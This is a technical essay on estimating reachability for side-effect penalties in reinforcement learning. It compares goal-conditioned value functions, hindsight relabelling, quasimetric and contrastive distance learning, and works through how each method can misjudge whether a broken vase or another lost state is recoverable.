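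Thirty options are a small sample, but each option needs its own policy, so a sample of 18,400 would take 18,400 policies. A single network can output the values of all options and update them all on each step, but the designer still has to choose the number of options in advance. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) points out that this number limits what the agent can learn, and that the right choice depends on unknown features of the environment. The policies also have to work from every state the agent may be in, including states after an accident. If a policy trained in a tidy room gets stuck on shards, the penalty treats its target as unreachable even when a better policy could get there.

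Training is also unreliable. The method worked with linear functions and a few options but failed when Gregor and colleagues substituted neural networks. They got it to work by alternating between training the policy with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the policy fixed. With a continuous range of options, only some runs succeeded. The reward also discourages exploration. When an option ends in a new state, the inference network has not yet learned to associate that state with the option, so the agent receives a low reward and learns to avoid the state. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), a comparison of such methods, describes the same effect and calls the reward a noisy signal that makes training unstable. Reference states found this way would therefore cluster in areas the agent already knows, as visited states do.

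Gregor and colleagues' second version drops the list of options. One network chooses actions, and another tries to infer each action from the observation at the end of the trajectory. They estimated that the agent could reach about 403 states in a gridworld of four rooms, 221 in a three-dimensional environment and 1,200 on a six-by-six board with three movable blocks. In the four rooms, the end points were spread almost uniformly over the squares within reach, as an average over states requires. But the board with blocks allows about 236,000 arrangements of the agent and three identical blocks, and the trajectories there were only 15 moves long, so a sample of their end points would omit any arrangement that takes longer to reach.

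The more recent *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) gives each skill certain target state variables and penalizes the agent for changing any others. Such skills could ensure that the sample includes targets for every vase, provided the designer has already divided the state into variables and given each vase its own. The penalty is a weighted distance from the starting state, so it applies whether or not the agent can reverse the change.

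### Keeping the sample or redrawing it

A designer who has a source of reference states can draw one sample and keep it, or draw a new one at every step. Keeping one sample makes the penalty consistent, since the same pair of current and baseline states always gets the same value. But it also makes sampling errors permanent. If a side effect makes 0.1% of states unreachable, 99 out of 100 samples of 10 random states will contain none of them, and the agent will never be penalized for the side effect, however often it occurs. In the remaining one, the penalty will be 100 times too large every time.

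With a new sample at each step, the expected penalty is correct. A reinforcement learning agent maximises expected reward, so in principle its best policy is the same as under the exact penalty. But the sampled penalty is noisy, because the same side effect now produces a penalty of 0 about 99% of the time and 0.1 about 1% of the time. The standard deviation is 0.01, ten times the mean, and about 10,000 repetitions are needed to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the mean.

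The baseline determines how quickly these repetitions accumulate. If the agent compares its state with the one it would be in had it done nothing since the start, it receives a penalty for lasting damage at every later step, and 100 steps give 1,000 samples, with a 63% chance of including an affected state. If the baseline assumes only that it did nothing on the last step, it receives a penalty for each action once, so the damage has to show up in a single set of 10 samples.

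The 100-state store falls between the two, because each update draws 10 different states but always from the same slowly changing 100. Even if those 100 were a uniform random sample, there would be a 90% chance that a loss of 0.1% of states included none of them, and redrawing from them would not help until the contents changed. A designer could also keep one sample for a whole episode and redraw it before the next, so that all actions within an episode are evaluated against the same reference states. If the source covers the whole state space, no state would be permanently excluded, but with 10 states per episode the agent could still cause a loss of 0.1% of states without penalty in 99% of episodes.

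## Learning one value function for every goal

Even with a sample of targets, the table of reachabilities grows with the number of states. A neural network can replace the table because it estimates reachability for any pair of states, including pairs that never came up in training. For their experiments with future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues used a universal value function approximator (UVFA), a type of network introduced in *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015).

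### From one goal to all goals

An ordinary value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect from each state under one fixed reward function. An agent with many goals could learn a separate value function for each. An older system, Horde, did this and updated all of them from the same stream of experience. But fully separate functions share nothing, so practice at reaching one spot on the floor does not improve the estimate for the spot next to it. A UVFA takes the goal as a second input:

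V(s, g; θ)

Here s is the state, g is the goal and θ denotes the network's weights. Neighbouring states usually have similar values, as do neighbouring goals, and the network can use both patterns.

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching g, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. Arriving after N steps is then worth γ^N, so the value of the best policy is R(s;g). Other reward schemes contain the same information on a different scale. *GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent stay at the goal and collect 1 at every step, and *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives it −1 for every step before it arrives.

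| Reward | Value if the goal is N steps away | Reachability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on arrival, then the episode ends | γ^N | V |
| 1 at every step, starting on arrival | γ^N / (1 − γ) | (1 − γ) · V |
| −1 at every step before arrival | −(1 − γ^N) / (1 − γ) | 1 + (1 − γ) · V |

The last two rows assume that the agent can remain at the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues used γ = 0.98, so their values lie between −50 and 0, and an error of 1 in the value is an error of 0.02 in reachability.

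The simplest UVFA feeds the state and the goal into one network. Schaul and colleagues mostly used a two-stream design, in which one network maps the state to a short vector φ(s), another maps the goal to a vector ψ(g), and the value is their dot product. This design suits a penalty that uses a set of reference states, because the designer can compute their goal vectors once after each weight update and store them. Evaluating a new state then takes one pass through the state network and one dot product per reference state.

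The two-stream design also allows training in two stages. Schaul and colleagues wrote known values into a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and searched for short vectors whose dot products reproduced the table. They then trained the two networks to output these vectors. In a small gridworld this was about ten times faster than training both networks directly on the values.

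They measured how well the network generalised on a scale where optimal behaviour scores 100% and random behaviour 0%. After training on a random half of the goals, the network gave useful values for the other half. Generalising to a new region was harder. In a gridworld with four rooms, they trained on goals in three rooms and tested on goals in the fourth, where the policy scored 24%. If a penalty used reference states in a room that supplied no training goals, it would therefore depend on poor estimates, even if the agent had often walked through that room.

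### Learning from goals reached by accident

A reward that arrives only at the goal gives an agent little to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent must turn a random starting pattern into a random target pattern within n steps. The agent only has to flip the bits that differ from the target, but with 40 bits, an untrained agent visits at most 40 new patterns per episode out of about 10¹². It almost never reaches the target, so nearly every episode earns the same low reward. A standard deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a value for each action in each state, solved the task only up to 13 bits.

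Hindsight experience replay learns from these failures. After an episode, the algorithm stores every step with the goal the agent was pursuing. It then stores the same steps again with a different goal, such as the state in which the episode ended, and recomputes the rewards. An episode that failed to reach one pattern becomes a successful example of reaching another. Changing the goal is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not their effects. With this change, the same network solved the task with up to 50 bits.

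They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target position. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. The best substitute goals were states that the arm reached later in the same episode, with four or eight substitutes for each original goal. Substitutes drawn at random from all the states encountered so far did worst. Hindsight relabelling is still the standard method for goals with a yes-or-no reward, according to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026).

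Relabelling has a drawback for computing a penalty in random environments. Lei and colleagues note that it can bias training, and list several attempts to correct this. For example, suppose a lever sends the agent to the left or the right room with equal probability. The agent aims for each room twice and reaches it once. For the left room, memory holds the two episodes that aimed for it, one successful and one not, plus relabelled copies of the two episodes that ended there, both successful. Three of the four examples are successes, so the estimated probability of reaching the left room is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

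### The future-task experiment

Krakovna and colleagues derived their 2020 method from the idea that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. An agent that has broken the vase cannot put flowers in it afterwards. So they added a reward for being able to complete a future task:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · average over all goals g of V(s,g)

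A future task is to reach a goal state g, with a reward of 1 on arrival, so V(s,g) is R(s;g). The weight D is 1 in the last state of the episode and 1 − γ in every earlier state. The discounted weights add up to 1 however long the episode lasts, so the agent cannot collect more of this reward just by taking longer.

In this form the reward makes the agent interfere, for instance by taking the sushi off the conveyor belt to keep future tasks that involve it possible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore introduced an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start and is now in the baseline state. Both agents set out for g, and the reward of 1 arrives only when both are there. If our agent needs n steps and the reference agent n′, then in a deterministic environment the value is

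γ^max(n,n′) = min(γ^n, γ^n′)

The loss that relative reachability assigns to the same target can be rewritten as

max(γ^n′ − γ^n, 0) = γ^n′ − min(γ^n, γ^n′)

Reward and loss therefore add up to γ^n′, which depends only on the baseline state. The agent cannot change that state, so it maximises the reward by minimising the loss. For example, with γ = 0.95 and a reference agent three steps from the goal, the sum is 0.857. If our agent is five steps away, its reward is 0.774 and its loss is 0.084, after rounding. If it is two steps away, its reward is 0.857 and its loss is 0, so being closer than the reference agent earns no extra reward.

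The equivalence fails when chance is involved. Suppose each agent can reach g with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and ignore discounting. The probability that both arrive is 1/4. If our agent makes its own arrival certain, that probability rises to 1/2, so it gains from interfering, although the relative reachability loss is zero in both cases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving both agents the same random events, but write that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

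Their UVFA consists of an origin network for the starting state and a goal network for the target. Each has one hidden layer of 30 units and outputs five numbers. The dot product of the two sets of five numbers goes through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. When the agent takes action a in state x and arrives in y, the algorithm draws 10 goals from a store of 100 encountered states and moves each estimate V(x,a,g) towards

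γ · max over actions b of V(y,b,g)

with the value at the goal itself equal to 1. In the deterministic case, the same network can supply both values in the minimum, one for the current state and one for the baseline state.

The agents trained on five gridworlds, including the sushi belt and the board with a box that can get stuck in a corner. The measure in Sushi is how often the agent interferes with the dish. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path. Soko-coin comes with two or three boxes and as many coins, and the agent causes a side effect each time it pushes a box into a position from which it cannot recover it. The numbers are averages per episode over the last 1,000 episodes:

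| Agent | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin-2 | Soko-coin-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, UVFA | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
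| Future tasks, baseline, UVFA | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The network prevented most side effects, and it ran on Soko-coin-3, where the exact method could not. But the share of side effects that remained grew from 12% in Vase to 22% in Box, 27% in Soko-coin-2 and 35% in Soko-coin-3. Four small environments are too few to establish a trend, but we would expect this increase if the estimates get worse as the number of states grows.

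The averages probably combine two groups of training runs, one that nearly always failed and one that rarely did. Krakovna and colleagues trained 50 UVFA agents per environment and give margins of ±0.05 for Vase and ±0.06 for Box. If these are standard errors, they match a split in which 6 of the 50 Vase agents broke the vase in practically every episode and the other 44 almost never did. For Box, the matching split is 11 agents that failed and 39 that didn't. Certain trained networks would then make the error consistently, and a designer could find them by testing each agent before use.

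The exact and learned agents differed in more than the network, so the gap between them is not a clean measure of approximation error:

- **Discount.** Exact agents used 0.99 and UVFA agents 0.95. A target 20 steps away has a reachability of 0.82 with the first and 0.36 with the second, so the two kinds of agent were optimising different rewards.
- **Training length.** Both trained for 50,000 episodes on the three simpler environments. On Soko-coin, exact agents had a million episodes and UVFA agents 100,000.
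- **Weight of the auxiliary reward.** Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest β at which the agent still did its task. Exact agents had to earn the full task reward, while UVFA agents had to earn only 90% of it.

The looser rule for β probably helped the UVFA agents avoid side effects, since it let them give up some task reward in exchange. The shorter training on Soko-coin probably hurt them. The experiment measured only behaviour, so it cannot show which of at least four possible kinds of error in the learned values caused the remaining side effects.

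### Taking the maximum of noisy estimates

The update uses the largest of the estimated action values in the next state. This maximum tends to be too high, even if the individual estimates are right on average, because an action is more likely to be selected when the network overestimates its value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) cites an earlier result that if the errors of m actions are uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, the update overestimates its target by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1). The paper also proves a lower bound on the overestimation for states in which all actions are equally good.

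When the target of a reachability penalty is out of reach, all actions are equally good because none of them can reach it. Suppose the vase is broken, the target is a state with the vase intact, and the agent has five actions, whose value estimates have errors of up to 0.01. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.0067 on average. Each estimate builds on estimates from one step later that have the same excess, and since no path ends at the target, the excess accumulates to 0.0067/(1 − 0.95) = 0.13 with γ = 0.95. With γ = 0.99, it would accumulate to 0.67.

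In the baseline state, the vase is intact and the target is, say, three steps away. If one action is clearly the best at every step, errors this small cannot change which action ranks highest, so the estimate stays close to the true 0.86. The measured loss is therefore about 0.72 instead of 0.86. The penalty is too small because the bias raises estimated reachability more for targets the agent has made unreachable than for those it can still reach. The sigmoid makes this worse because its output is always above 0, so it overestimates the reachability of every unreachable target even before the maximum is taken.

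Double Q-learning is the usual remedy for overestimation. One network chooses the best action and another estimates its value, so if the first network chooses an action because it overestimated it, the second is not especially likely to overestimate it too. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested a version called Double DQN on Atari games. The ordinary network's estimates were consistently higher than the returns its policies achieved, while Double DQN's were much closer, and scores improved on several games. Double DQN uses an older copy of the same network for the second estimate, so the errors are not fully independent. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes it as only a partial remedy for this reason. A designer using the trained network in a penalty would also need to separate choosing from estimating when computing reachability, because that step takes a maximum over actions too.

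### Five numbers per state

A dot product of short vectors cannot reproduce every possible table of reachabilities. For example, if ten rooms are sealed off from one another, the undiscounted reachability is 1 within a room and 0 between rooms. Reproducing this exactly with a plain dot product requires ten mutually perpendicular directions, but vectors of five numbers allow only five. One of the best possible fits, measured by squared error, pairs the rooms and gives each a reachability of 0.5 from itself and 0.5 from its partner. If the agent then moves from one room of a pair into the other and the door locks permanently behind it, the measured loss of reachability is zero.

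*Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), which still uses the plain dot product, gives a formula for the change in value between two states that shows why. Applied to the penalty, it says that the loss of a target y before the cut-off at zero is

(φ(b) − φ(s)) · ψ(y)

This formula measures the agent's damage only through the difference between two short vectors, one for the baseline state and one for the current state. If the network gives both states the same vector, the formula gives a loss of zero for every target.

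The sigmoid relaxes the limit considerably. It turns any large positive product into almost 1 and any large negative one into almost 0, so only the signs have to be right. Three numbers are then enough for the ten sealed rooms. Two place the rooms around a circle, and the third sets a threshold that only a room's own position exceeds. Intermediate values, such as 0.86 for three steps and 0.81 for four, require more precision. Krakovna and colleagues also tried vectors of 10 and 50 numbers and settled on 5, so longer vectors evidently didn't help enough in their small environments to justify the extra difficulty of training.

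Larger environments may need longer vectors than goal-reaching research suggests. When Schaul and colleagues varied the vector length, the agent's behaviour was already optimal with short vectors, but the error in the values kept shrinking as the vectors grew. To act well, an agent only needs to rank its actions correctly. A designer who chooses the length by how well the agent reaches its goals could therefore choose vectors that are much too short for the penalty to be accurate.

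The simplest remedy is to lengthen the vectors until the error on held-out pairs stops falling. *Bilinear value networks* (2022) instead makes the goal vector depend on both the current state and the goal. The network can then represent everything the plain version can and more, but the designer can no longer compute the reference vectors once and reuse them for every state. A single network that takes state and goal together also avoids the limit and has the same drawback. Most goal-reaching methods use one.

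### Targets that only look reachable

Suppose a robot has practised going to various spots in a room, sometimes with the vase intact and sometimes after breaking it. Hindsight relabelling replaces each goal with a state from later in the same episode. Once the robot has broken the vase, every later state contains a broken vase. Unless the robot also pursued its original goals after breaking the vase, the training data never pair a current state with a broken vase and a goal with an intact one, so the network has to extrapolate. In the training data, the distance between the two positions determined the value, so the network will probably give "three steps away, vase intact" a reachability of 0.86 even after the vase has broken. The baseline value is also 0.86, so the robot would receive no penalty for breaking the vase.

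A false reach is an estimate that a state is reachable when it is not. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) attributes such errors to hindsight relabelling, which teaches an agent only about targets it has experienced. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same warning. Both papers concern planners, which may pursue impossible goals.

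The problem is worse for methods that imitate relabelled episodes without estimating values. They treat every episode as a success at some goal and ignore any failure to reach the original one. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) uses these failures as negative feedback.

*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* recommends widening the set of substitute goals. Goals taken from other episodes would pair states where the vase is broken with goals where it is intact, and goals from a generative model would cover targets that do not exist. Random goals from past experience gave the worst results in training a robot arm to act, but they provide these broken-to-intact pairs. The store of 100 states in the future-task experiment also provides them, as long as it contains states with the vase intact.

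Such pairs correct the estimate slowly because no single step proves that the vase is gone for good. The only evidence is that the reward never arrives. Each round of updates over all states multiplies the highest false value by γ, so reducing that value to a twentieth of its original size takes 59 rounds with γ = 0.95 and 299 with γ = 0.99. During this time, the penalty for breaking the vase is too small.

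A designer might also check the trained network for states it wrongly treats as reachable. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* proves that values for a sufficiently rich set of goals determine the environment's dynamics, and gives a method for extracting a model of those dynamics from the values. A single generic goal is enough in a finite deterministic environment, while a finite stochastic environment needs at least as many goals as states. If the learned values make an intact vase reachable from a broken one, either the extracted model contains a step that mends the vase or the values are inconsistent with one another, and either would be a warning sign. The model could also predict the result of a no-op, which the penalty needs for its baseline. The method recovered accurate dynamics in small control tasks, but nobody appears to have tried it on a penalty.

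### Goals beyond the agent's skill

Reachability is defined by the best possible policy, but a network can learn only from what the agent has managed to do. In the 40-bit task, every pattern is reachable from every other in at most 40 steps. With γ = 0.98, a target 20 flips away has a reachability of 0.67. Without relabelling, the network gets no successful examples, so its estimate for practically every target falls to 0. If one action then permanently jams half of the bits, almost all patterns become unreachable, but the estimates were already 0, so the penalty for jamming the bits is also 0.

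The same would happen with a household robot that has not learned to pick up cups. Its estimate for "cup on the shelf" might be 0.02 where the true value is 0.6. If it smashes the cup, the measured loss is at most 0.02. The penalty then protects only the things the robot can already handle, although the owner may use the others every day. The penalty can also be too large if the robot has never practised in the situation that its action created.

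Matthews and colleagues describe how this error arises in a UVFA. If an agent has never reached a goal while pursuing it, the network's estimates for that goal will probably all be close to zero, even if the agent has reached it by accident while pursuing another goal. To correct this, they update the network on every goal after every step. Doing this by relabelling would be slow, so their network takes only the state as input and outputs the values of all goals at once. On a version of the game Craftax with 512 goals, this was 34% slower than learning about a single goal per step, and 264 times faster than relabelling each step with all 512.

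The method requires a finite list of goals, and a fixed sample of reference states can serve as that list. A single pass through the network would then give the reachability of every reference state. Because each update covers all goals, including those the agent can no longer reach, the method should also reduce false reach.

The all-goals network has to divide its capacity among all goals, and it did worse than an ordinary UVFA on some easy ones. Matthews and colleagues therefore train both networks on the same experience. In one version, the agent acts on a weighted sum of their estimates, with a small weight α on the all-goals network. When the ordinary UVFA still gives a hard goal a value of zero, the sum ranks the actions as the all-goals network does, which is enough for the agent to start reaching the goal. But the sum is far too low as a value estimate: with α = 0.1 and an all-goals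 estimate of 0.6, it is 0.06. A penalty should therefore use the all-goals estimate directly for such goals.

Updating on every goal helps only with goals that the agent has already reached, even by accident. The estimates also change as the agent improves, so the penalty for smashing the cup is almost zero early in training and much larger once the robot has learned to lift cups. A designer could avoid this by first training the agent to reach goals in a simulator or a room where damage doesn't matter, then adding the task and the penalty.

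## Learning how far apart two states are

A goal-conditioned value function learns reachability from a reward that arrives only at the goal. Other methods drop the reward and learn the temporal distance d(x,y), the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, from recordings of which states followed which. In a deterministic environment, the distance under the best policy converts directly into reachability:

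R(x;y) = γ^d(x,y)

An impossible target is infinitely far away, but a network can output a large finite distance instead. With γ = 0.95, a distance of 100 steps gives a reachability of 0.006, so any larger distance has nearly the same effect on the penalty. With γ = 0.99, reachability falls to a similar level at about 500 steps.

The conversion is less simple when chance is involved. The door that opens on one attempt in ten takes ten attempts on average, so the formula gives 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, but the true reachability with γ = 0.9 is 0.47. If the agent might never arrive, the average number of steps is infinite and the formula gives 0, even for a target the agent reaches half of the time.

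### Going and returning

Breaking a vase takes one step, and unbreaking it is impossible. An ordinary distance, such as the length of the straight line between two embeddings, is the same in both directions and cannot express this. A quasimetric can. As with an ordinary distance, every state is at distance 0 from itself and a detour is never shorter than the direct way,

d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z)

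but d(x,y) and d(y,x) may differ.

This triangle inequality also shows how much damage a symmetric distance would hide. To reach a target y from the current state s, the agent can first return to the baseline state b and continue from there, so d(s,y) is at most d(s,b) + d(b,y). It follows that R(s;y) is at least γ^d(s,b) · R(b;y), and that the loss of any target is at most

1 − γ^d(s,b)

A symmetric distance is the same from s to b as from b to s. If the robot breaks a vase in one step and γ = 0.95, the measured loss of every target is therefore at most 0.05, the same limit as for one step across an empty floor. But the true loss of the target "robot here, vase intact" is 1.

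In *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023), Wang, Torralba and colleagues compared the two kinds of distance on MountainCar, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. Gravity and momentum make many moves easier in one direction than in the other. They divided the car's position and velocity into 160 × 160 bins so they could compute the true distances, and gathered training data with random actions. When the car had to reach the hilltop, both distances scored about 96 out of 100. When it had to reach nine different states, the quasimetric scored 86 and the symmetric distance 73.

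### Counting the steps in a recording

The simplest training signal is the number of steps between two states in the same trajectory. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, pick two states sᵢ and sⱼ of a trajectory, with i ≤ j, and train a network to minimise

(d(sᵢ,sⱼ) − (j − i))²

Learning the distance between two states is ordinary supervised learning, and it works with camera images. A real robot hand learned to turn a valve by 180 degrees in eight hours, using the negative of the learned distance to a goal as its reward. A person only had to answer ten questions about which outcome they preferred.

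Minimising the squared error trains the network to predict the average number of steps taken by the policy that gathered the data, not the number the best policy would need. A robot that starts with a wall behind it and wanders at random along a corridor needs about 100 steps on average to get 10 squares ahead. With γ = 0.95, its estimated reachability would be 0.006, instead of 0.60 for the direct path. The labels also cover every later visit to a state, not just the first. If the robot stands still for a while, the data contain pairs of identical states labelled 1, 2 or 3 steps apart, and the network learns a nonzero distance from a state to itself. Hartikainen and colleagues reduce the first problem by alternating between measuring distances and improving the policy. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this ends with a policy that takes the shortest path.

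The average includes only the attempts in which the agent reached the goal, so the distance is too optimistic when outcomes are random. In their example, one path to the goal has a single intermediate state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise gets stuck permanently. Another path has two intermediate states and always succeeds. The learned distance along the first path is 2 however small p is, so an agent that minimises distance always chooses the riskier first path.

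The same thing would happen with a vase the robot has left teetering on the edge of a shelf. Suppose it settles upright one time in a hundred and otherwise falls and breaks. In the recordings where it settled, "vase upright" comes one step after "vase teetering". The recordings where it fell contain no such pair, so they don't affect the average. The average distance is therefore 1, which gives an estimated reachability of 0.95, but the true reachability is 0.0095.

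A pair that never occurs in one trajectory, such as a broken vase followed by an intact one, has no label. Labels also can't exceed the length of a trajectory, so the network is never trained to output a very large distance. With trajectories of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, even the largest label corresponds to a reachability of 0.37. Hartikainen and colleagues acknowledge that finite trajectories bias distances towards zero, but did not find this a major limitation in practice. They also write that a learned distance is meaningful only for states like those in the training data, so they choose goals from states the agent has visited. This precaution doesn't help when the distance is used in a penalty, because the robot may have seen both the broken and the intact vase many times without ever seeing the broken one become intact.

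### Sorting pairs into near and far

A coarser method predicts only whether the agent can get from one state to another within k steps. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, trained a classifier to do this and rewarded an agent for finding observations more than k steps away from those in its memory. They trained the classifier on pairs of observations from a single sequence, using pairs at most k steps apart as positive examples and pairs separated by more than a fixed multiple of k as negative ones. They left out the pairs in between to keep the two groups distinct.

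The training pairs ignore direction. The images just before and just after a vase breaks form a positive example in either order, so the classifier learns that an intact vase is within k steps of a broken one. That does little harm when the aim is to find new places, but in a penalty it hides the damage. A designer could keep only pairs in the order in which they occurred. "Broken, then intact" would then be neither a positive nor a negative example, and the output would depend on how the network generalises. (Classifiers that learn temporal order use the missing direction as their training signal.)

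Like the distances of Hartikainen and colleagues, the classifier reflects the policy that gathered the data. It uses only targets that did turn up, so it also treats a lucky outcome as reliable. Some negative examples are wrong. If the robot leaves a spot and 50 steps later arrives one step away from it, the two observations count as far apart. With k = 5, the classifier treats a target six steps away the same as an impossible one, so its output is too coarse for a discounted penalty. Longer distances require chaining several short ones.

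### Pushing states apart

Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), the method of Wang and colleagues, estimates distances under the best policy. It trains a quasimetric to

maximise the average of d(x,y) over random pairs of states, subject to d(u,v) ≤ 1 for every observed step from u to v

They compare this to pulling apart two objects connected by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart the objects can get. Likewise, if the data contain a path of n steps from x to y, the triangle inequality limits d(x,y) to at most n. The maximisation raises d(x,y) until it reaches the limit set by the shortest path. As in the tabular method, this path can combine steps from different recordings.

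The network consists of an encoder and a formula that turns two encoded states into a distance. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality whatever the weights are. Wang and colleagues prove that every quasimetric, with its sign reversed, is the optimal value function of some environment, so the restriction doesn't exclude any pattern of finite distances. They also prove that the method recovers the true distances if the dynamics are deterministic, the data cover enough of the environment and the model can represent every quasimetric. No update takes a maximum over noisy action values, so the overestimation that affects goal-conditioned value functions doesn't arise in the same way.

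Because QRL assumes deterministic dynamics, a door that has opened once counts as one step away, as it does in the table. In practice, the constraint applies only on average, and the mean squared excess over one step can be as high as ε². Rare transitions can therefore have large errors. With ε = 0.1, the learned distance for a transition that makes up one in 10,000 of the recorded steps can be 10 steps too long if all the others are exact.

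If no chain of recorded steps leads from x to y, nothing limits d(x,y), and the maximisation keeps raising it. In the implementation the distance stays finite, partly because Wang and colleagues give distances that are already large less weight in the maximisation. A large distance is useful for a penalty on breaking a vase, since the distance from the broken vase to the intact one should be large. But training also raises the distance between states that are actually close if the recorded data contain no path between them.

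### Telling future states from random ones

Contrastive learning trains a network to tell which states really followed a given state. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, pair a state s and action a with a later state from the same trajectory as a positive example, and with a random state from the data as a negative one. They draw the delay at random and choose a delay of t steps with a probability proportional to γᵗ, so that near futures count for more. Writing p(g|s,a) for the probability of drawing g in this way, the ideal network outputs

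f(s,a,g) = log( p(g|s,a) / p(g) )

where p(g) is how common g is among all the future states in the data.

The ratio shows how much more likely g has become, and is not yet a reachability. A state that is rare in general but likely from s can have a ratio of 1,000. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, remove this dependence by subtracting the network's output for s from its output for g itself. For a fixed policy, and leaving out the action, this gives

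d(s,g) = log( p(g|g) / p(g|s) )

because p(g) cancels. They call this the successor distance and prove that its minimum over all policies is a quasimetric even when the dynamics are random.

The successor distance fits the penalty remarkably well. Every visit to g begins with a first arrival after some number of steps N, and from then on the agent's future is the same as if it had started at g. Therefore p(g|s) = E[γ^N] · p(g|g), and

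e^(−d(s,g)) = p(g|s) / p(g|g) = E[γ^N]

With the best policy for g, this is exactly R(s;g). The formula gives the correct value of 0.47 for the door. It also works for states that don't last, such as the dish of sushi that passes the third square in three steps' time. With γ = 0.9, p(g|s) is 0.073 and p(g|g) is 0.1. Their ratio is 0.73, which is the exact reachability.

*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that contrastive learning can recover the distance under the policy that gathered the data, but not the optimal distance. Wang and colleagues reported that on MountainCar, the values it learned mostly resembled those of the random policy behind the data. It scored 54 on the nine goals and 72 with a quasimetric network, while QRL scored 86. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025)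 starts from contrastive estimates and adds constraints that roughly resemble the equations for optimal values.

Many random pairs never occurred in the same trajectory. Such a pair appears only as a negative example, so the ideal output is minus infinity and the reachability is 0. This is correct for getting from a broken vase to an intact one, but wrong for a target that the agent could have reached and didn't. *ViSA* (Nakamura, Yamanokuchi et al., 2026) describes this error for states that take special conditions or several stages to reach. The training data rarely contain these states as positive examples, so the network misjudges how reachable they are. To correct this, ViSA adds states from later in the same trajectories as extra information that shapes the embedding.

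### Impossibility leaves no record

In a deterministic environment, one recorded success proves that a target is reachable, but no recording can prove that it is unreachable, because the agent might have arrived with a different policy or more time. Every method therefore needs some rule for pairs of states with no recorded path between them.

The tabular method treats two states as unreachable until it finds a path between them. In their ideal form, QRL and contrastive learning follow the same rule, but their networks also generalise, so they may link states that no data connect. For MountainCar, Wang and colleagues computed how well an agent would do if it planned perfectly using only the transitions in the data. That agent scored 69 on reaching the hilltop and 76 on the nine goals, while QRL, trained on the same data, scored at least 96 and 86. QRL's network had evidently filled in connections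 that the data lacked, and enough of them were right to improve its performance.

Such guesses tend to be right in MountainCar because a car behaves almost the same at two slightly different speeds. With a vase, the same generalisation can produce a false reach, as it can in a goal-conditioned value function. Two camera images that differ only in whether a small vase is broken look almost the same, so the network may place the intact state one step away from the broken one. QRL pushes the two states apart whenever it samples them as a pair, but in a large environment it may rarely sample such pairs.

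A training method can explicitly allow for an unseen pair of states being either reachable or unreachable. In *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, Yang and Pajarinen (2025) train a classifier with reached pairs as positive examples and random pairs as unlabelled ones. They assume that a fixed share of the unlabelled pairs, set to one half, is reachable, and their loss function corrects for the error of counting those pairs as negatives.

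In the room with ten vases, that would be far too high. A random target is out of reach if any vase is broken now and intact in the target, which has a one-in-four chance for each vase. So only (3/4)¹⁰, or 5.6%, of pairs are reachable. Yang and Pajarinen use the classifier to pick goals for training, and they would rather count an unreachable goal as reachable than miss a reachable one. A penalty would need a different balance between these two errors. Their classifier also receives only the output of a goal-conditioned value function, so if that function is wrong about the broken vase, the classifier cannot correct it.

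Failed attempts are the most direct evidence of impossibility. If an agent tries 300 times to get from a broken vase to an intact one and never succeeds, its chance of success per attempt is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the policy the agent used, and for other tasks, such as setting a toppled chair upright, a more skilful agent might succeed where this one failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent should test pairs of states that its network places close together although the data contain no short path between them. This is a sensible way to find pairs that the network wrongly treats as reachable, but testing whether a broken vase can become intact again requires a broken vase, so a designer would have to run such tests in a simulator or on objects that nobody minds losing.

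### False shortcuts

The planner in *Search on the Replay Buffer* connects stored states into a graph, uses distances predicted by a neural network as edge lengths, and searches for the shortest path. The search adds up short distances to estimate long ones, so the network only has to be accurate over short ranges. However, the search tends to choose edges whose lengths the network has underestimated.

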